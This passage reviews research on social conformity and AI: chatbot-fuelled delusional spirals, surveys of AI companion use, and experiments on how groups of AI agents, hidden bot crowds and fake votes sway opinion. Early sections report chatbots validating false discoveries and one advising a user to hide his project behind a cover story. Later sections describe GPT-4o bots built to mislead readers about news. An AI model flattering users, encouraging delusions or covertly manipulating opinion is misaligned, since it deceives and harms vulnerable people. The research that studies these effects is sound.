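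According to WAER (2026), Brooks became less certain as the silence continued. He then described ChatGPT's claims to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance that they were real at close to zero. When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it finally told him that none of it was true. He was deeply shaken, had suicidal thoughts, and later went into therapy.

Gemini only partly resembles the ally in Asch's experiments. Asch's students could see the correct line and needed someone to make it easier to say so. Brooks couldn't judge the mathematics himself, so Gemini helped him mainly by providing information. He had also begun to doubt before he asked Gemini, and someone without doubts might never have looked for a second opinion.

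Gemini was useful because it disagreed. If it had also praised the theory, Brooks would probably have counted this as independent confirmation, just as Dorothy Martin did when two undercover observers joined her group. This could easily happen to other users. *DelusionEval* (2026) had newer chatbots continue conversations from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals, starting at various points, and the chatbots still showed many of the behaviours typical of such spirals. A user who pastes weeks of conversation into a second chatbot may therefore get the same behaviours from it, and would have a better chance of an honest answer by asking it a fresh question.

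News of someone else's experience can also provide the missing disagreement. A man called James in the reports believed his chatbot was conscious, and he was building it a new home on a computer in his basement. KION quotes the chatbot advising him to call the project "an Alexa that listens better" rather than a digital soul, to give them more time. This cover story made objections less likely. James started to see what had happened to him when he came across a newspaper article about Brooks.

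### What the cases leave open

These cases don't show how often such delusions occur, because reporters and researchers start with people who came to harm and talked about it, and don't count the users who had equally long and flattering conversations without trouble. The 18 users behind *DelusionEval* had recognised that they had been in a delusional spiral. People who still believe in their discoveries would be unlikely to volunteer for such a study, so the cases may overrepresent people who recovered.

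The case reports also don't establish what caused the delusions. Brooks had no earlier illness, but nobody can observe what he would have believed that month without a chatbot. 404 Media reports that with some systems, users are more likely to show signs of a mental health crisis the longer a session continues. This may be because long sessions wear down people's judgment, or because people already in difficulty find it harder to stop.

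Unlike converts' own stories, transcripts record what each side wrote at the time, so researchers can see which idea came first and who encouraged it without relying on anyone's memory. *DelusionEval* keeps the user's side of a conversation fixed and changes the chatbot. That is a sound way to compare chatbots' behaviour, but it can't show whether the user would have believed a different reply.

### Whether users become enclosed

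Even without a group, an assistant could dominate what a person hears if it replaced the other people they talk to. Surveys suggest this is uncommon. In 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed nearly 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33 percent had used AI as a companion and that about 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship.

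These two figures suggest that most people who use AI as a companion have a friend they see in person. Even if all of the 7 percent who lacked an in-person friendship used AI this way, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users. The calculation is rough because, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*, both percentages are medians across countries.

Some of these friendships may also be weaker than "strong" suggests. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) reports that only 41 percent of young people rated their in-person friendship as high-quality. In 14 of the 16 countries, Gallup surveyed people online without selecting them at random, so the most isolated people may be missing from the sample.

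After Gallup adjusted for other factors, AI companion users had about 70 percent higher odds of reporting high loneliness than other young people, according to Pplware. For example, if 25 percent of other young people were very lonely, about 36 percent of companion users would be. The researchers caution that loneliness may lead people to AI, that AI may affect their social lives, or that something else may explain both.

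Among American adults, too, few users prefer AI to people. Hindustan Times' *Are we giving up on each other when we befriend AI bots?* reports an Elon University survey in which 27 percent of adult internet users had significant social or emotional interactions with AI. The university questioned 1,000 such users in more detail. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ازدياد شعبية «رفقاء الذكاء الاصطناعي» في أميركا*, 59 percent of them preferred talking with friends or family, and 11 percent preferred talking with AI. That 11 percent amounts to about 3 percent of adult internet users, or several million people.

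Counting friends may miss a narrower kind of isolation, in which people have company but discuss one subject only with an assistant. In the same survey, 39 percent of these users said they sometimes told AI things they didn't tell other people. CBS News' *More teens say they're using AI for friendship* describes a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an organisation that studies children's use of media, in which 33 percent of teenagers had discussed something serious with AI instead of with a person.

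The Rithm Project, a nonprofit concerned with human connection, surveyed 2,383 Americans aged 13 to 24 and identified a group it calls "Private Processors". According to KIRO 7's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’*, these people say they have many friends, but they regularly take their problems to AI because they feel unable to bring them to anyone around them. One 24-year-old went back to using AI after he noticed that people were tired of hearing him complain about the same thing.

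Daytop had to forbid letters and phone calls to keep newcomers from hearing other opinions. Nobody stops Private Processors from talking to their friends, but their friends can't disagree with them on subjects they keep to themselves. Researchers would learn more about this kind of isolation by asking people who else knows what they discuss with an assistant than by asking how many friends they have.

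## Experiments with groups of agents known to be AI

In 2014, Brandstetter and colleagues repeated Asch's line experiment with robots as the accomplices and found that people were less willing to follow robots than other people. Vollmer and colleagues reported in 2018 that children went along with a group of robots while adults resisted, but Salomons and colleagues found the same year that adults can conform to robots too. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) concludes from this work that people follow robots less than humans when they can easily see the answer, but more on uncertain tasks such as judging emotions. According to *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026), people need to meet at least three robots before they see them as a group.

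### One, three or five agents with the same arguments

Chat agents have no bodies and can't turn to look at anyone, so people might not see them as a group. Song and colleagues tested this by having one, three or five agents make the same prepared arguments about self-driving cars and violent video games. In the instructions, the researchers told all the participants (the paper gives both 93 and 94 as the total) that they would be talking with AI. Each person had one discussion with agents that shared their view and one with agents that opposed it. A separate host agent introduced the topics and called on the speakers, which had first names and cartoon faces.

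Participants rated their agreement with statements about each topic before and after the discussions, on a scale from 1 to 6. When three agents shared the opposing arguments between them, participants moved 0.51 points towards the agents' side on average. When a single agent made the same arguments, they moved 0.16 points away from its side, which is too little to distinguish from no change. The three agents had some effect even though every participant knew that they were software.

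The evidence for this is fairly thin. Each condition had only about 30 people, and given how widely their answers varied, the true difference between three agents and one could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1 points. The three-agent group also moved further than the one-agent group on only one of the two topics, video games. On the other, self-driving cars, the number of agents made no detectable difference.

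Participants also rated how much they had felt they had to agree. With opposing agents, the average was about 2.9 out of 7 for one agent and about 3.8 for three or five. Song and colleagues then asked directly whether people had felt any pressure to agree. One person in the one-agent group (3 percent) described some, compared with four in the three-agent group (12 percent) and six in the five-agent group (20 percent). Some of them described feeling excluded, and one compared the five agents to a high-school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI".

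The host may have caused some of that feeling. One participant said the host had stressed that the other agents agreed, which left the participant as the odd one out. Another recalled hearing something like "Bella, Cody and Nathan all agree" and briefly feeling like an outsider. A host can't report agreement among agents when there is only one. The agents in the larger groups also praised each other's points. So participants in those groups met more speakers, saw a display of unity, and were sometimes told they were alone in their opinion. Deutsch and Gerard's theatre-ticket experiment suggests that such signs of belonging together can matter a great deal, so agents that took turns without showing unity might have produced less pressure.

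About a third of participants found the opposing agents' arguments accurate and convincing, whether they heard them from one agent, three or five. Ratings of informational influence did not differ reliably with the number of agents either. Song and colleagues suggest that people treated several agents with the same opinion as one system repeating itself. That would be a sensible response to voices that lack independence, but it would mean the agents' influence was mainly normative, the kind Deutsch and Gerard thought a measuring instrument could hardly have. Self-ratings are weak evidence of this, since Asch's volunteers badly underestimated how much the group had swayed them.

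### Whether five agents provoke resistance

Increasing the group from three agents to five did not strengthen the effect, and people who faced five opponents did not move reliably further than people who faced one. Song and colleagues explain this by reactance, in which people resist a message because it feels like a threat to their freedom to choose. On this account, a group of three was large enough to persuade people, but a group of five provoked resistance.

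Song and colleagues did not measure reactance, though, and some of their other results don't fit it well. If five agents provoked resistance by pressing too hard, people should have felt more pressure from five than from three. More people in the five-agent group mentioned pressure in their own words, but the two groups' average ratings of pressure were almost the same (3.75 and 3.85). Reactance should also have led fewer people to change their opinions with five agents than with three. But when people described how the opposing agents had influenced them, 37 percent of the five-agent group reported some change of opinion, compared with 29 percent of the three-agent group and 18 percent of the one-agent group.

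The drop from three agents to five may also be chance variation between small groups of participants, because the experiment found no reliable difference between the two conditions. Asch's results also levelled off after three opponents, and researchers did not need reactance to explain that. Age is an unlikely explanation. The five-agent group was about seven years younger on average, but where Song and colleagues found any link between age and opinion change, younger people changed their opinions more.

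When the agents agreed with them, participants with five agents moved 0.58 points further from the middle of the scale, while those with three moved only 0.13 points. Song and colleagues see this as the other half of the pattern, since a large group can strengthen a view it doesn't threaten. But participants with a single supportive agent moved 0.25 points, more than those with three, and did not differ reliably from either larger group. If larger groups do strengthen an existing opinion, the effect doesn't grow steadily with group size.

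A follow-up, *The More, the Stronger?* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer effect of five agents. People discussed two paintings with either one AI agent or five, and the five shifted opinions significantly more. Few people have a settled opinion of a painting they have just seen, or much reason to defend one. The researchers say the factors that may change the effect include prior beliefs, whether the agents' comments seem authentic, and whether people think an AI's taste resembles their own.

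### Three labelled bots in a quiz

*Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) describes a simpler experiment from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was available. In it, 72 students at Heidelberg University answered 23 general-knowledge questions and gave their opinions on six economic policies, first alone and then again after seeing the answers of three bots. The instructions stated plainly that the others were bots and could make mistakes. The bots had nicknames and computer-generated faces, and their answers appeared after short delays, as if each were thinking. They gave no reasons for their answers.

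The bots all gave the same answer to 20 of the 23 knowledge questions. The researchers measured conformity as the share of possible switches towards the bots' answers minus the share of possible switches away from them. Suppose a student's first answers differed from the bots' on ten questions and matched them on ten others. If she then switched to the bots' answer on seven of the first ten and away from it on one of the second ten, her score would be 70 − 10 = 60 percent. The average score was 63.4 percent.

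On the policy questions, the bots' position depended on the student's first answer. For some students, the bots took a position two steps from the student's, towards the opposite view, on a five-step scale. For others, they took a more extreme version of the student's own view. On average, students moved 22.9 percent of the way to the bots' position, which is a little under half a step when the bots were two steps away. Whether the bots opposed the student's view or took it further made no reliable difference.

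The 63.4 percent isn't comparable with Asch's 36.8 percent. Asch's students could see the right answer, whereas many of the Heidelberg students were guessing, and those who had done worst alone followed the bots most. The Heidelberg students also had 10 seconds per question in the second round instead of 20, and only that round counted towards their earnings. These conditions gave those who were guessing good reason to take any help available.

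The experiment had no group that answered twice without seeing any bots, so nobody knows how many answers would have changed anyway. This is probably not a serious problem for the knowledge questions. Each had five options, so students who guessed again would seldom have switched to the bots' answer and would often have switched away from it. It matters more for the policy questions, where people who give a strong answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time. This tendency would make bots on the opposing side seem to have moderated students' views. But it should also have made bots with a more extreme version of the student's view seem to fail, and they did about as well as the opposing bots. The tendency can't easily explain both results, though it could have distorted the size of either.

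It is also uncertain how many students kept in mind that they were playing with bots. When the researchers later asked students to describe "the others", 90 percent did not call them bots. Some weren't sure what the others were, and some credited them with personalities or political views. In a game that followed, students could entrust up to ten tokens to one of the bots, and 78 percent sent five or more.

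Students who didn't mention that the accounts were bots had just read the instructions and may have thought it too obvious to write down. But at least a few seem to have forgotten or doubted them. For those students, the experiment was closer to a test of a crowd not known to be AI than of an openly AI group. People may forget a label shown at the start of a session once the accounts have faces and names.

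### Advisers that can disagree

The researchers had made Song and colleagues' agents and the Heidelberg bots unanimous, but Tsuchiya and Baba used AI advisers that made their own predictions and sometimes disagreed. In the main study, 260 people in Japan each made one of three kinds of prediction from short profiles: whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. For each of 50 cases, they gave an answer, read the advice of one, three or five advisers, and then gave a final answer.

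Each adviser was a decision tree rather than a chatbot. A decision tree is a simple program that makes a prediction by working through a series of questions, in this case about the profile. GPT-4o put the tree's reasoning into words. Every tree was right in exactly 70 percent of the cases, while the participants were right about 64 percent of the time before they saw any advice.

The number of advisers made little difference to how much people relied on them. In the income task, people who had first disagreed with the advice switched to it 54 percent of the time with one adviser. They switched to the majority's answer 64 percent of the time with three advisers and 60 percent with five. The differences in switching were not statistically reliable in any task.

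But these averages combine unanimous panels with split ones. The table separates the two and shows how often people who had disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

| Advisers | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three, all agreeing | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three, split 2 to 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five, all agreeing | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five, split 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
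| Five, split 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Unanimous panels had far more influence than a single adviser, while closely split panels had less. Increasing a unanimous panel from three to five members added little influence except in the reoffending task.

In all three tasks, people followed three unanimous advisers more often than a four-to-one majority, and a single adviser more often than a three-to-two majority. If advisers judge independently and are equally reliable, each dissenter cancels out one supporter, so someone who only weighed the votes would find both options in each pair equally convincing. The comparison is rough, because different people saw panels of different sizes and the trees had all learned from the same 500 cases, but it suggests that people gave unanimity some weight of its own.

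Part of the effect must come from the cases, because Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign unanimity at random. Panels were unanimous when the trees happened to give the same answer, which would happen more often on clear cases. Someone who disagreed with all of them had probably misjudged a fairly easy profile, and might have changed their answer after reading one good explanation. Unanimous panels were also right more often, so it was usually wise to follow them.

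People also followed the AI advisers when they were wrong. In the income task, participants who started with the right answer kept it only 21 percent of the time when all three advisers were wrong, and 60 percent of the time when two of the three were wrong.

Few people felt pressured. On a scale from 0 to 6, their ratings of how pushy the AI felt averaged between 1.1 and 1.6, and did not rise with panel size. In one of the nine combinations of task and panel size, people who felt more pressure also switched more often, but one such result in nine could easily be chance. Some participants wrote that a majority seemed more likely to be right or that they had treated the advice as a vote. A few did feel pushed, including one who wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring."

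Tsuchiya and Baba also tried to make the advisers more like people by giving them photographs of faces, personal names and a conversational style. Another 88 participants got advice from panels of three of these advisers. People in a separate check found them more human, but participants switched about as often as with the plain panels and on average felt no more pressure. The Heidelberg researchers think that faces and nicknames helped their bots to influence students, but they had no faceless bots for comparison.

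### Three opponents over four rounds

In the experiment by Lee and Lee, 127 people in Britain and the United States discussed two questions with three GPT-4o agents. One question was about values or preferences, such as whether restaurant customers must always leave a tip, and the other was about facts, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family. Participants marked their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 at the start and after each of four rounds of messages. For some participants, all three agents opposed their first answer throughout. Others had one opponent and two supporters. The rest started with the same split, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

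On factual questions, people with three opponents moved furthest from their first answers. In the paper's statistical model, they averaged about 31 points away over the four rounds, compared with 24 for people with one opponent and 18 for those whose supporters changed sides. On value questions, people moved about 11 points whatever the agents did.

However, these figures count movement in either direction. On the factual question, 24 percent of people with three opponents were closer to the agents' side after every round than at the start, 17 percent were further from it after every round, and the rest varied. When movement away from the agents is subtracted from movement towards them, the model gives an average shift of about 12 points towards three opponents and about 13 points towards a single opponent when the other two agents supported the participant. Three opponents made people change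 their positions more than one did, but didn't bring them any closer to the opposing side.

Even the 13 points may be due in large part to chance. After the first round, people with one opponent had moved about 12 points towards it, while people whose supporters would later change sides had moved only about 1 point. Lee and Lee had treated the two groups identically until then, yet the gap of 11 points was about as large as the effects they were trying to detect.

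Three opponents also had more chances to argue than one, because GPT-4o wrote new messages for each agent as the discussion went on. Unlike Song and colleagues, Lee and Lee did not hold the arguments constant, and they had no group that talked with a single agent. The experiment therefore can't show whether people responded to the number of opponents or to the number of reasons they gave. The agents may not always have opposed people as planned. One participant who was meant to face three opponents wrote that "All AIs aligned with what I already thought".

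Lee and Lee asked participants whether social pressure had led them to give answers they didn't believe. Most said it hadn't, and reports of this didn't vary with the number of agents that had opposed them. Such reports were more common on factual questions than on value questions, which is surprising if people mainly hide their true opinions on matters of taste and morals. Perhaps those who moved their slider on a factual question were less sure afterwards what they believed.

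### When one agent disagrees

One ally reduced errors to a quarter in Asch's experiments. A dissenting machine had a smaller but still noticeable effect in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels. When one of five advisers disagreed with the others, switching fell from 67 to 38 percent in the reoffending task and from 65 to 42 percent in the dating task. In the income task it fell from 88 to 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically reliable. In the reoffending and dating tasks, four advisers and a dissenter had about as much influence as one adviser alone.

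Disagreement among AI advisers weakens their influence, but it doesn't necessarily help people find the right answer. When the advisers split more closely, three to two, in the income task, participants' confidence in their answers fell from 3.8 to 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Their accuracy didn't improve in any of the tasks.

Participants in Lee and Lee's experiment rated the agents as more trustworthy, useful and fair-minded when one opposed them and two supported them than when all three opposed them. People may prefer agents that agree with them, although participants' ratings of the lone opponent were not reliably lower than their ratings of the two supporters. A second paper about the same experiment, Lee and Lee (2026), *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, reports that some participants dismissed the supporters as "yes-men" and thought the opponent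 more independent. Anyone who has used a sycophantic assistant has reason to discount its support. The dissenter in Asch's experiment offered more valuable support because he seemed to risk the same embarrassment as the student.

The second paper also has the most direct evidence of reactance to AI groups. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, or didn't respond to what people had written, participants often concluded that the agents were putting coordinated pressure on them. Some said they then held their opinion more firmly. One asked why nobody was raising a counterpoint. These are participants' own explanations after the event, so they can't show how common the reaction was or whether it changed the average. But they suggest that reactance may depend less on the number of agents than on how rehearsed their agreement sounds. Three agents were enough to provoke it here, although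 Song and colleagues had attributed it to the increase from three agents to five.

Agents that change their minds in front of the user might look less rehearsed. One participant who saw supporters change sides wrote, "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something." On factual questions, that group had hardly moved towards the opposing view after two rounds, then had moved about 3 points after the first supporter left and about 8 after the second. Asch's students also began to conform when their last supporter had gone. But the changes over time were not statistically reliable, and other participants found the sudden reversals confusing or suspected they were staged.

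### Where the experiments conflict

The experiments differ on whether more agents have more influence, and on whether that influence comes from pressure or from information.

| Experiment | Type of question | Did the number of agents matter? | Pressure or information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Two public issues | Three had more influence than one, but five did not reliably | Felt pressure rose and informational influence did not |
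| *Social Conformity to Bots* | General knowledge and economic policy | No comparison with one bot | No direct measure, but weaker quiz players conformed more |
| Tsuchiya and Baba | Predictions with a right answer | Not on average, though unanimous panels had more influence than one adviser | Mostly information, with little felt pressure |
| Lee and Lee | Facts and values | No comparison with one agent | Little reported compliance, whatever the agents did |

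Tsuchiya and Baba present their result as a counterexample to the idea that people learn nothing from agreement among AI agents. Their participants had to predict something that was true or false, so it made sense to ask how many advisers agreed. The advisers also gave separate explanations based on different features of a profile, and they sometimes disagreed, so participants could see that agreement was not automatic. Song and colleagues' participants discussed self-driving cars, where there was no right answer, and the agents never disagreed with each other.

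The difference in felt pressure probably comes more from how the agents behaved. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers appeared one after another, gave their reasons and stopped. They did not talk to or compliment each other, and no host remarked that the participant was outnumbered. Song and colleagues' agents behaved more like a social group. Even so, their participants' average ratings of felt pressure stayed below the middle of the scale, so the two experiments disagree about whether a panel creates mild pressure or hardly any.

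The findings on facts and values may conflict less than they seem to. The Heidelberg students followed the bots much more on general knowledge than on policy, although the two scores measure different things. Lee and Lee found that the arrangement of the agents mattered only on factual questions. Song and colleagues found an effect on one opinion topic, whether violent video games promote violence, but that question is largely factual. The effect did not appear on the other topic, whether self-driving cars should be allowed, which depends more on values. With only one topic of each kind, this difference could be a coincidence.

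The painting results fit a division between facts and values less well, because five agents changed people's opinions on a pure matter of taste. How settled an opinion is may matter more. A person can be quite unsure about a painting or a koala, but most people decided long ago whether they leave tips. If so, a group known to be AI would have most influence on undecided people. The experiments so far provide little evidence about people with firm religious or political convictions, because Song and colleagues deliberately chose fairly neutral topics, and Lee and Lee chose value questions on which people were unlikely to hold extreme views.

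All four experiments in the table also ended within a single session, and none compared what people told the agents with what they said in private. Answers on a slider or questionnaire could therefore reflect compliance, a brief change of mind or a lasting one. The agents were also much weaker than those of late 2026. Song and colleagues' single agent recited prepared arguments and did not persuade people on average, while Hackenburg and colleagues' systems, which could answer each objection, changed people's views more than champion debaters did. Adding two more agents may have less effect when one is that persuasive.

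The experiments disagree about the effect of adding agents largely because they included different kinds of groups. Every group of three in Song and colleagues' experiment was unanimous, so adding agents always added agreement. Tsuchiya and Baba's larger panels were sometimes unanimous and sometimes split, and averaging them together hid the extra influence of the unanimous ones.

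## Experiments in which machines may be taken for people

Song and colleagues suspected that their participants treated five openly artificial agents as one system repeating itself. If participants had believed that five strangers were typing, the same messages would have looked like separate judgments from people who could think less of anyone who disagreed. Mahmoodi's experiment also gives a reason to expect a difference, since people listened more to an adviser who had listened to them, but only when they thought the adviser was human.

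People often can't tell whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025), 680 Americans discussed three topics online in groups of five, and some groups had AI writing tools. Participants suspected about 14 percent of the others of using AI in groups without the tools and 38 to 44 percent in groups with them, although 64 to 94 percent of participants in the latter had used the tools at least once. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people were poor at spotting hidden bots during five days on a test platform. Most members of a hidden AI crowd can therefore be expected to pass as people, but their readers will already doubt some of the real people around them.

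### False popularity

The simplest way to fake a crowd is to show a number. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, while others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided the visitors who saw download counts among eight separate "worlds", each with its own counts starting at zero. A song's quality therefore could not explain why it succeeded in one world and failed in another.

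The counts made popular songs more popular and made success harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) measure this inequality on a scale from 0, where all songs have equal shares of the downloads, to 1, where one song has nearly all of them. When the songs appeared in a grid in random order, counts raised inequality from 0.25 to 0.35. When the page listed them from most to least popular, inequality was 0.51, compared with 0.20 for a randomly ordered list without counts.

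Part of that larger effect came from position, because visitors tried songs near the top of the list more often even when they saw no counts. Krumme and colleagues also separated the decision to try a song from the decision to download it after listening. They closely reproduced the results with a model in which other people's downloads affected only the first decision. This suggests that the crowd mostly influenced which songs visitors tried rather than which ones they liked, though a good fit doesn't rule out some effect on the second decision.

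Those download counts were real. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants that reversed the songs' true popularity ranking, so that visitors saw high counts for songs few people had chosen. The false counts weakened the link between a song's appeal and its eventual popularity. They also reduced total downloads, according to the paper's summary, perhaps because visitors spent their time on songs they didn't like and then left.

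Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, studied a news site where readers rate each other's comments. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. A single false positive vote made later readers 32 percent more likely to rate the comment positively and raised final ratings by 25 percent on average. Readers tended to correct false negative votes.

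Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes how the computer scientists Glenski and Weninger automated the manipulation. Their program picked out 93,019 new posts on the discussion site Reddit and, at random, voted each one up, voted it down or left it alone. These single votes had a large effect on the posts' scores four days later. The other users had no way of knowing that a machine had voted, so the program was the simplest form of hidden AI crowd, with one member that only voted.

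The difference between positive and negative votes suggests that fake accounts can make a comment look popular more easily than disliked. Newcomers at Daytop Village met both approval and rebuke, and a crowd that could supply only approval would lack much of the programme's force. But readers who correct one unfair vote might not resist forty hostile replies, which these experiments didn't test. They also recorded clicks, which take a second and commit people to very little.

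### Comments that state a view

Readers learn more from comments than from votes, because comments show what other people think and often why. PsyPost's *Comment threads can influence climate change attitudes by altering perceived consensus* describes an experiment by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, in which people read a post about climate change followed by comments that all took the same side. The thread directly affected beliefs only among people who spent at least 100 seconds on it. But it also changed people's impression of what most readers thought, and those whose impression changed tended to change their own beliefs in the same direction.

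That is close to the mechanism a hidden AI crowd would need. The last step is the weak point, because the researchers assigned the comments but not the impressions people formed from them. Someone convinced by the arguments might then have assumed that other readers were convinced too.

A few comments don't always change people's opinions much. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people rated their stance on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football or weight-loss drugs, read three messages from their peers, and rated it again. The overall distribution of opinion changed only slightly, towards more balanced positions.

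Lu, Lim and Yin (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences*, put AI-written comments into such a thread without labelling them as AI. They told 176 Americans that other paid participants would be reviewing political news stories with them. In the control condition, each story came with three comments by real people. In a second condition, GPT-4o bots added three comments of their own, and in a third the bots replied to the human comments instead. The bots always defended false stories and cast doubt on accurate ones.

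Both kinds of bot made people worse at telling true stories from false ones. The researchers measured this by taking how often a participant called true stories real and subtracting how often they called false stories real. Bot comments lowered this score by 0.61 standard deviations and bot replies by 0.73, even though participants could earn a bonus for accuracy. Participants also became less willing to share true stories, but no more willing to share false ones.

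The bots misled participants mostly when a story favoured the political side the participant opposed. Lu and colleagues suggest that in these cases the bots told people what they already wanted to hear. This fits accurate stories, where the bots gave people a reason to dismiss unwelcome news, but it fits false stories less well, because the bots were endorsing claims that favoured the other side.

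The bots wrote half the comments or fewer, so their effect didn't depend on a unanimous thread. But they also gave reasons, and participants in the control condition read fewer messages in total. The same three arguments in a single comment might have worked equally well. Participants never estimated what most readers believed, so the experiment can't show whether the bots gave them a false impression of majority opinion or made a good case.

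### Mixed groups that agree on a description

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, followed groups in which people and AI agents developed a shared convention from scratch, whereas the people in Lu and colleagues' experiment saw a thread that was already finished. All 24 members of a group saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, a program paired them at random, and both partners described the figure in one sentence before seeing what the other had written. They then saw a score for how similar their sentences were in meaning. People earned money for similar descriptions, regardless of what the descriptions said.

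The human participants, recruited from Chinese universities, knew that any partner might be a person or an AI and that their session might contain no AI. The researchers gave each group a different share of AI agents and measured the average similarity of the members' final descriptions, with 1 meaning identical.

| Share of agents | People in the group | Final similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.70 |
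| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

When a group had only a few agents, they went along with the people and slightly strengthened the consensus. When agents made up a third or half of the group, agreement fell, because the two sides had different styles and neither fully adopted the other's. When agents made up 75 percent of the group, agreement recovered, but in the agents' style: the group listed triangles and squares instead of settling on images such as a sitting rabbit, as the human-led group had.

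Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' influence to two tendencies. Agents built on the same model described the figure in similar ways from the first round, before any of them had interacted, and they changed their wording less than people did. Their agreement therefore came mostly from the model they shared. Someone who kept encountering the same phrasing from apparently different partners could easily have mistaken it for a convention that the group had worked out together.

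Each share of agents had only one group, so any single figure could reflect that group's peculiarities. The drop at one-third is better supported, because two other groups with the same share but different instructions to the agents also converged poorly. A fourth group, with a weaker model, reached 0.73. The share at which agents disrupt a group therefore seems to depend on how consistently the agents behave.

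### Resistance to partners who seem artificial

After the game, participants reviewed nine of their exchanges. For each, they guessed whether the partner had been human and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. With the other measured factors held constant, they were 0.46 points less willing when they thought the partner was an AI. Their willingness also rose by 0.23 points for each standard deviation closer the description was to the group's average. On these figures, a description from a partner who seemed artificial would need to be about two standard deviations closer to that average to be as acceptable as one from a partner who seemed human.

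In the groups with up to 50 percent agents, people were less willing to adopt descriptions from partners they judged to be AI. In the 75 percent group, they were 0.88 points more willing. Chen and colleagues conclude that conformity pressure gradually overcomes the resistance, but the reversal comes from six people who made at most nine judgments each. The researchers also expected the group norm's influence to grow with the share of agents, but the measured increase was not statistically reliable.

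In Chen and colleagues' study, participants decided for themselves whether a partner was human or an AI after reading the descriptions. The researchers didn't tell some participants that a partner was human and others that the same partner was an AI, so participants may have attributed the descriptions they disliked to machines. In that case, dislike would have caused the suspicion, and the 0.46 points would overstate the effect of a belief about identity alone.

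People in the group that was 75 percent agents also agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group that was 12.5 percent agents. They wrote what the group wrote without much liking it, which looks like compliance in Kelman's sense, with payment as the favourable reaction they sought. The pressure didn't require disapproval from the agents, since a poor match already cost people money.

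The experiment also provides little evidence about how quickly people would change their values, because a shared description is not a value. Participants had not grown up believing that the figure was a rabbit, and they would not have to explain to their families why they now called it two triangles.

### Opinions that pass through a network

In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) used a claim on which people do hold opinions, that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. They arranged 25 positions in a five-by-five grid and gave each one a statement for or against the claim. In each of eight rounds, a new participant took over a position, read three to five statements from it and its neighbours, chose one and rewrote it. One network was all people, another was half people and half copies of the model Grok,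 and the rest were all Grok. Participants didn't know which statements a machine had written.

The researchers scored statements as 1 for the claim, −1 against it and 0 for neutral, and measured polarisation as the variance of these scores. An even split between the two sides would give a variance of 1, and complete agreement 0. The human network ended at 0.45, the Grok networks at an average of 0.36, and the mixed network at 0.20. Statements against the claim disappeared from the mixed network.

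Gaubert and colleagues ran the human and mixed networks only once each and call their results preliminary, so the difference between the two may not show that agents drew people into a consensus. They ran the Grok networks 21 times, and the margin of error they report implies that individual runs typically differed from the average by about 0.3. The human and mixed networks differed by only 0.25, so chance could easily explain the gap if networks with people in them vary as much.

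The instructions further limit what the result shows. Participants had to choose "the answer this group would most likely agree with" and then rewrite it so that the group would accept it. A vegetarian and a butcher could both have followed these instructions and written the same sentence. When the researchers asked Grok for its own opinion instead, polarisation in the all-Grok networks ended at 0.57 rather than 0.36, so predicting what a group will accept and stating a view are different tasks even for a language model.

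### What a label changes

In the experiment that Hedrih described, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found that labeling messages as AI-generated took away almost none of their influence (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*). Such a label should reduce a message's influence if believing that the speaker is human adds to it. GPT-4o wrote every message, whatever the label said, and a third group of readers saw no label.

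The AI label lowered the message's effect by about 1 point on a 100-point scale compared with the human label, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a 2.9-point loss to a 0.8-point gain. The effect with the AI label differed from the effect with no label by 0.1 points. Among older participants, the AI label did reduce persuasion, by about 3 points compared with the human label. Of the readers who saw no label, 39 percent guessed that the author was human, 31 percent guessed an AI, and the rest were unsure.

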